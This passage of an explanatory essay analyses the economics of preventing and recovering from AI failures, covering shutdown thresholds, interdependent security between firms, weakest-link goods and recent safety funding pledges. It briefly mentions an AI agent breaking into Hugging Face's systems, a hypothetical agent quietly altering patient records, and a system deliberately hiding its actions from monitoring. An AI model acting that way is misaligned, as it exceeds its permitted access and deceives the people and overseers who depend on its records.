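If hospitals and water companies had practised working without the networks, so that the shutdown cost only $50 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. The government could then act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier, while the system was easier to stop. There would also be more false alarms. At the 1% threshold, 99 out of 100 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary, compared with 96 out of 100 at the 4% threshold. Officials who had ordered several unnecessary shutdowns might find the next one hard to justify.

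More selective measures would reduce the disruption further. Jackson recommends that data centres develop ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off all the others. He also wants infrastructure operators to keep manual or older systems to fall back on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls resilience measures highly tractable, unlike slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. But it also says that the public can't tell how well existing plans would hold up if a whole country lost critical infrastructure. Until somebody tests such plans at that scale, their tractability remains largely unproven. The preparation would still help with storms, power cuts and ordinary cyberattacks.

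### Speed, visibility and reach

Resilience suits failures that are slow, visible and local, because people then have time to act, know that they should, and can get help from places the failure hasn't reached. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others hold, and a lack of time can sometimes be remedied.

Knight Capital's faulty trading software did its damage in 45 minutes. People may always be too slow to stop a failure like that, but an automatic limit can be fast enough. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes and automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Such limits work when someone has decided in advance what counts as abnormal and the system can't change them.

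Hidden failures are harder to deal with. Suppose a hospital keeps 30 days of backups, and a faulty agent quietly alters patients' records. If nobody notices for 72 days, which is how long the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed at Anthropic, every backup contains the altered records and the backups do almost nothing to limit the damage. Keeping some older copies would help, but better detection would help with more kinds of failure, which is a reason to fund monitoring before larger reserves. Both monitoring and reserves are less reliable against a system that deliberately conceals what it is doing.

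How far a failure spreads matters because recovery depends on outside help. If a region has 20 hospitals of equal size, each with 10% spare capacity, and one closes, the other 19 can take all its patients. If ten close at once because they used the same AI model, the remaining ten have room for only a tenth of the patients who need to move. In a global failure, no unaffected region can send help.

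If a misaligned system were fast, hidden and global, responders could do very little, so almost all the useful spending would have to come before anyone ran it, on prevention or on reducing exposure. Many failures, however, have only some of these traits. In Bernardi and colleagues' example, institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI, a failure that is slow, potentially global and partly visible as it happens. Responders would have plenty of time to act, but the failure may never look like an emergency.

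## Protection shared among firms and countries

In the worked examples, one developer caused the failure, suffered the loss and chose all the protection. Many real failures start in one organisation and harm another. The agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which has faced closer scrutiny since, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Hugging Face could have supervised its own models perfectly and still suffered the break-in. When many parties create and face the same risk, how much each should spend on protection depends on what the others do.

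### When one firm's failure reaches another

Economists call this problem *interdependent security*. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags from connecting flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

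In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each of two firms can lose L. A firm without prevention has a probability p of causing that loss to itself and a probability q of passing it to the other firm. Prevention costs c and removes both dangers, but it does not protect the firm from a failure that starts at the other. Their example uses L = 1,000, p = 20%, q = 10% and c = 185. The table applies these numbers, with amounts in millions of dollars, to two companies whose AI agents work inside each other's systems. Each entry is the cost of prevention plus the expected loss.

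| | B buys prevention | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A buys prevention | A 185, B 185 | A 285, B 200 |
| A doesn't | A 200, B 285 | A 280, B 280 |

If B buys prevention, A should too, because prevention costs A $185 million and saves it $200 million. If B doesn't, prevention saves A only $180 million, because one time in ten B's failure would have caused the loss anyway, so A should not buy it. The same reasoning applies to B. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms buy prevention and one where neither does, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Together the firms pay $370 million if both buy prevention and $560 million if neither does.

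There are two equilibria whenever

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

which here means a cost between $180 million and $200 million. At a cost of $250 million, each firm would refuse to buy prevention even if the other had bought it, although both would be better off if both did. The firms would then need an agreement that somebody could enforce. Between $180 million and $200 million, they only need a reason to start, because neither would want to stop.

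A small subsidy can be enough to get both firms to buy prevention. If prevention costs $185 million, a subsidy of slightly over $5 million makes it worthwhile for A whatever B does, and B then buys it without a subsidy. The two firms' combined costs fall by $190 million. In a larger industry, a regulator has to persuade enough firms for the rest to follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) found in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to persuade.

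The number of neighbours matters if a failure can spread to all of them. A dangerous bag goes to only one other airline, but a computer virus can reach every machine on a network. If ten unprotected neighbours each have an independent 10% chance of infecting A, there is only a 35% chance that none of them does. A's own prevention is then worth about $70 million instead of $200 million. With 30 such neighbours, it is worth about $8 million.

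These results depend on Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that two failures are no worse than one. Their later paper on such risks is titled *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003). Bankruptcy fits the assumption. A collapse of public trust in AI might fit it too, since Trout expects one developer's equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation. Ordinary break-ins don't fit it, because their costs add up. If every failure cost A another $1,000 million, A's prevention would save $200 million whatever B did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

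Damage limitation is more valuable to a firm when other firms neglect prevention, because it works wherever the failure started. Suppose A can halve its loss for $120 million. If B has bought prevention, A should still choose prevention, which brings its total cost to $185 million, compared with $220 million for damage limitation. If B hasn't, damage limitation brings A's total cost to $260 million, which is less than with either prevention or doing nothing. B faces the same choice, so both firms can end up choosing damage limitation at a total cost of $260 million each, even though prevention by both would reduce that to $185 million each.

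Liability could solve the problem if the firm where a failure began had to pay for all the harm. A would then buy prevention whatever B did, because prevention would cost $185 million and going without it would cost at least $280 million in expected losses and damages. But a court would have to trace the failure to its source, and the firm responsible would have to be able to pay. In an earlier version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal conclude that insurance and liability won't necessarily be enough, and turn to regulation, taxes and industry associations.

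Insurance weakens the incentive further if the premium doesn't depend on A's precautions. Muermann and Kunreuther studied the two problems together in 2008. Chong summarizes their work as asking how much insured people should invest in prevention when others can contaminate them.

### The weakest link and the best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified shared protection by how people's contributions combine. On a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* good. If several batteries fire at a missile headed for a city, only one needs to hit, so protection equals the largest contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ). This is a *best-shot* good. Many other goods depend only on the total contribution.

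AI measures of each kind appear under both prevention and damage limitation.

| Measure | Class | Whose effort decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a dangerous model against theft | Prevention | The least secure developer that has one |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Prevention | The least careful supplier |
| Discovering a better alignment method | Prevention | The best research team, if it publishes |
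| Developing a vaccine | Damage limitation | The best laboratory |
| Containing an outbreak or a computer worm | Damage limitation | The least prepared country or network |
| Stockpiling masks and spare parts | Damage limitation | Everyone, since the total counts |
| Keeping backups | Damage limitation | Mostly each organisation for itself |

Careful developers might pay for someone else's protection against theft. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Four have a 1% chance of losing theirs to thieves in a given year, and the fifth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft is 13.5%. If the four careful developers cut their own risk by nine-tenths, it falls to 10.4%. If they instead help the fifth halve its risk, it falls to 8.7%. The fifth developer is the best place to spend, although this isn't a pure weakest-link good because the other four still matter a little.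 A compulsory minimum standard would have a similar effect, but the developer that creates the risk would pay for it.

With best-shot goods, the problem is instead that everybody can wait for someone else to pay. For example, if an alignment method cost $500 million to develop and was worth $300 million to each of five developers, no developer would fund it alone, even though it would be worth $1.5 billion in total. This is one reason Trout thinks frontier developers do too little safety research. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short for best-shot goods than for weakest-link ones. Governments, foundations or a levy on the industry are therefore natural sources of money for research that everyone can use.

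It still makes sense to fund several teams, because nobody knows beforehand which alignment method or vaccine will work. Five independent projects that each have a 20% chance of success give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Once a method is discovered, every developer of a dangerous model still has to use it, so protection again depends most on the least careful developer.

### Countries without an outside insurer

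A firm can sometimes buy insurance from a larger firm, but a country usually can't insure itself against a national disaster. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, adapt Ehrlich and Becker's theory to that situation. They imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every six years with six-foot dikes and every eleven years with 15-foot dikes. The island can also limit the damage by storing goods in dry years for use in wet ones. To have ten tonnes ready for each flood, it must store two tonnes every dry year if floods come every six years, but only one tonne if they come every eleven. Prevention therefore reduces the amount the island must store each year to limit the damage.

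Ihori and McGuire assume that every flood does the same damage and that the islanders know how much safety each dike adds. They treat stockpiling as insurance at a fair price, because a country that insures itself has no reason to overcharge. In their general model, stockpiling also has diminishing returns, for example because large stores cost more to preserve.

Their most striking result concerns governments that make separate bodies responsible for prevention and stockpiling. Suppose the island's income is 100 a year, a flood does 60 in damage, and dikes costing 4 a year would reduce flooding from every second year to every sixth. Without dikes, the island stores 30 in each dry year, draws on the store in each wet year, and always has 70 a year to live on. With dikes, it needs to store only 10 in each dry year and has 86 to live on, so the dikes are worth building.

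But a dike ministry that takes the size of the annual contribution to the stockpile as fixed builds no dikes. People have 70 in both wet and dry years, so fewer floods would appear to help nobody. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. The ministry can correct it by counting the saving on stockpiles as a benefit of the dikes. It should then keep building until the last dollar spent on dikes reduces the expected loss by a dollar, as a risk-neutral developer would.

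Prevention disappears completely in this example because the stockpile makes wet years as comfortable as dry ones. Ihori and McGuire expect the same outcome when stockpiling has diminishing returns, but their proof assumes constant returns. If the stockpile replaced only half the loss, wet years would still be worse than dry ones, and the dike ministry might well build some dikes.

The assumption that no outside insurer exists is reasonable for the largest AI losses. The separation between prevention and damage limitation is also plausible, since many governments have one body to test AI models and others to prepare hospitals or power grids. The stockpile is a poorer analogy, because much of the damage limitation for AI is more like a fire brigade, which costs about the same whether it goes out once a year or once a decade. Prevention therefore saves little on it. No reserve can make a year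 with an irrecoverable failure as good as a year without one, so even an isolated prevention agency would see a large benefit in avoiding that failure.

Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments give too much attention to limiting damage and too little to prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view, that resilience is the neglected part. Ihori and McGuire derived their conclusion from their model, not from budget data. Their result is a good reason to make agencies take each other's savings into account, but weak evidence about whether prevention or resilience is underfunded in AI safety.

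Ihori and McGuire also consider two allied countries that benefit from each other's protection. Both prevention and damage limitation can easily be *inferior goods*, which people buy less of as they get richer. An ally's protection works like extra income, so each country spends less when the other spends more, until one country provides everything or each provides only one kind of protection. A country that provides everything is no better off than it would be alone, while its ally benefits without contributing. If they divide the work, both gain, but they still provide too little in total. Their example is the alliance between the United States, which mainly makes an attack less likely, and Japan, which mainly prepares to limit the damage from one.

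AI could produce a similar division for a simpler reason. Only a few countries host developers of the most capable models, and the rest have little control over how those developers train their models. Other governments can prepare for failures, but they also have reason to help pay for prevention abroad. If a country would lose $20 billion from the failure of a foreign developer's model, each percentage point cut from the probability of failure saves it $200 million on average. It could contribute to shared safety research or joint testing.

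### Does resilience make developers careless?

A developer has less reason to prevent failures if someone else makes them less harmful. In the worked example with floors, suppose the developer can buy only prevention, and outside preparation halves the loss from a failure from $10,000 million to $5,000 million. The developer then cuts prevention from about $74 million to $60 million, which raises the probability of failure from 2.2% to 2.4%. The expected loss still falls from $220 million to $120 million.

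If the developer bears the whole loss, it is right to cut back, because keeping prevention at $74 million would have cost $14 million more and reduced the expected loss by only another $10 million.

A developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm from a failure cuts prevention too far when resilience improves. It spends $28 million on prevention when a failure costs society $10,000 million. When resilience halves that cost, it spends only $14 million, and the probability of failure rises from 4% to 6%. Expected harm falls from $400 million to $300 million, but it would have fallen to $200 million if the developer had kept spending $28 million. The developer's $14 million saving therefore removes half the benefit of resilience.

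The floors limit this effect. In the version of the example without them, the probability of failure doubles whenever the loss halves, so expected harm doesn't fall. The only gain from resilience is then the money the developer saves on prevention.

Resilience can even increase total harm if it protects the developer more than other people. Suppose the halved loss is the developer's own, and outsiders bear a further loss that resilience doesn't reduce. The developer gains about $114 million, but the probability of failure rises by 0.2 percentage points. If a failure would cost outsiders more than about $57 billion, their expected loss rises by more than the developer gains.

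Economists have long expected this kind of offsetting. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 2002 model of fire protection by Orszag and Stiglitz, in which more public spending on security tends to reduce what individuals spend on it. Much of the evidence comes from road safety. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and shifted some of the danger to pedestrians. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea on American seat-belt laws and found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more dangerous to others.

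The seat-belt result is only mildly reassuring about AI. A driver wearing a seat belt still has good reason to fear a crash, but a developer may pay for very little of the harm it causes. Companies also set their safety budgets deliberately and may respond more closely to incentives than drivers do. A government that funds resilience or promises a state backstop could guard against developers cutting prevention in response by setting a separate prevention standard and keeping it in place as society becomes better prepared. In the example where the developer pays for a tenth of the harm, requiring it to spend $28 million on prevention would avoid $100 million of expected harm.

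### What laboratories, governments and foundations spend

The largest known pledge is from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, which has committed a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and health research. In December 2025 it had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four programmes, including AI resilience. In June the head of that programme, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Neither says how much of the $25 billion will go to resilience.

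The foundation also uses "resilience" more broadly than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its programme covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The work on model safety is mostly prevention. The biological work aims both to prevent harm and to limit it, since Zaremba wants to keep dangerous materials from malicious buyers and also to improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. In cyber defence, Zaremba expects to concentrate on important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves as large companies do. That is a sensible use of charitable money where everyone's safety depends on the least protected organisation.

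The table lists the foundation's pledges alongside other recent ones. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the company's own commitment to cyber defence. The figures for Britain come from Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledged by December 2025 | AI resilience and health research |
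| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Being finalised in June 2026 | AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $1 billion, including subsidised access, training and support | September 2026 | Cyber defence for essential services |
| UK government | £100 million | October 2026 | AI biosecurity laboratory |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits and model access | October 2026 | The same laboratory |

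Adding these amounts would be misleading. The $130 million may be part of the $25 billion, and credits for a company's own models probably cost it less than their stated value. Most rows also mix, or could mix, prevention with damage limitation.

Pledges also far exceed payments. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, when its holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026). Those totals cover all its programmes, including work unrelated to AI resilience. In September, for example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets for health research.

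Another weakness is that the $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to shares. A serious failure by OpenAI could therefore reduce the foundation's wealth just when society most needed help to recover. Vaccines, trained staff and repaired software that the foundation has already paid for don't carry that risk, which is a reason to spend on resilience early.

Developers' own spending on prevention is harder to estimate. Zaremba says that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure, and AI Frontiers puts developers' spending on safety research and compliance in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of this goes to salaries and computing power, which lists of grants leave out. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work in November but did not announce a budget. If each of them costs the company $1 million a year, the move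 would cost at least $100 million a year, not far below the $130 million in resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June.
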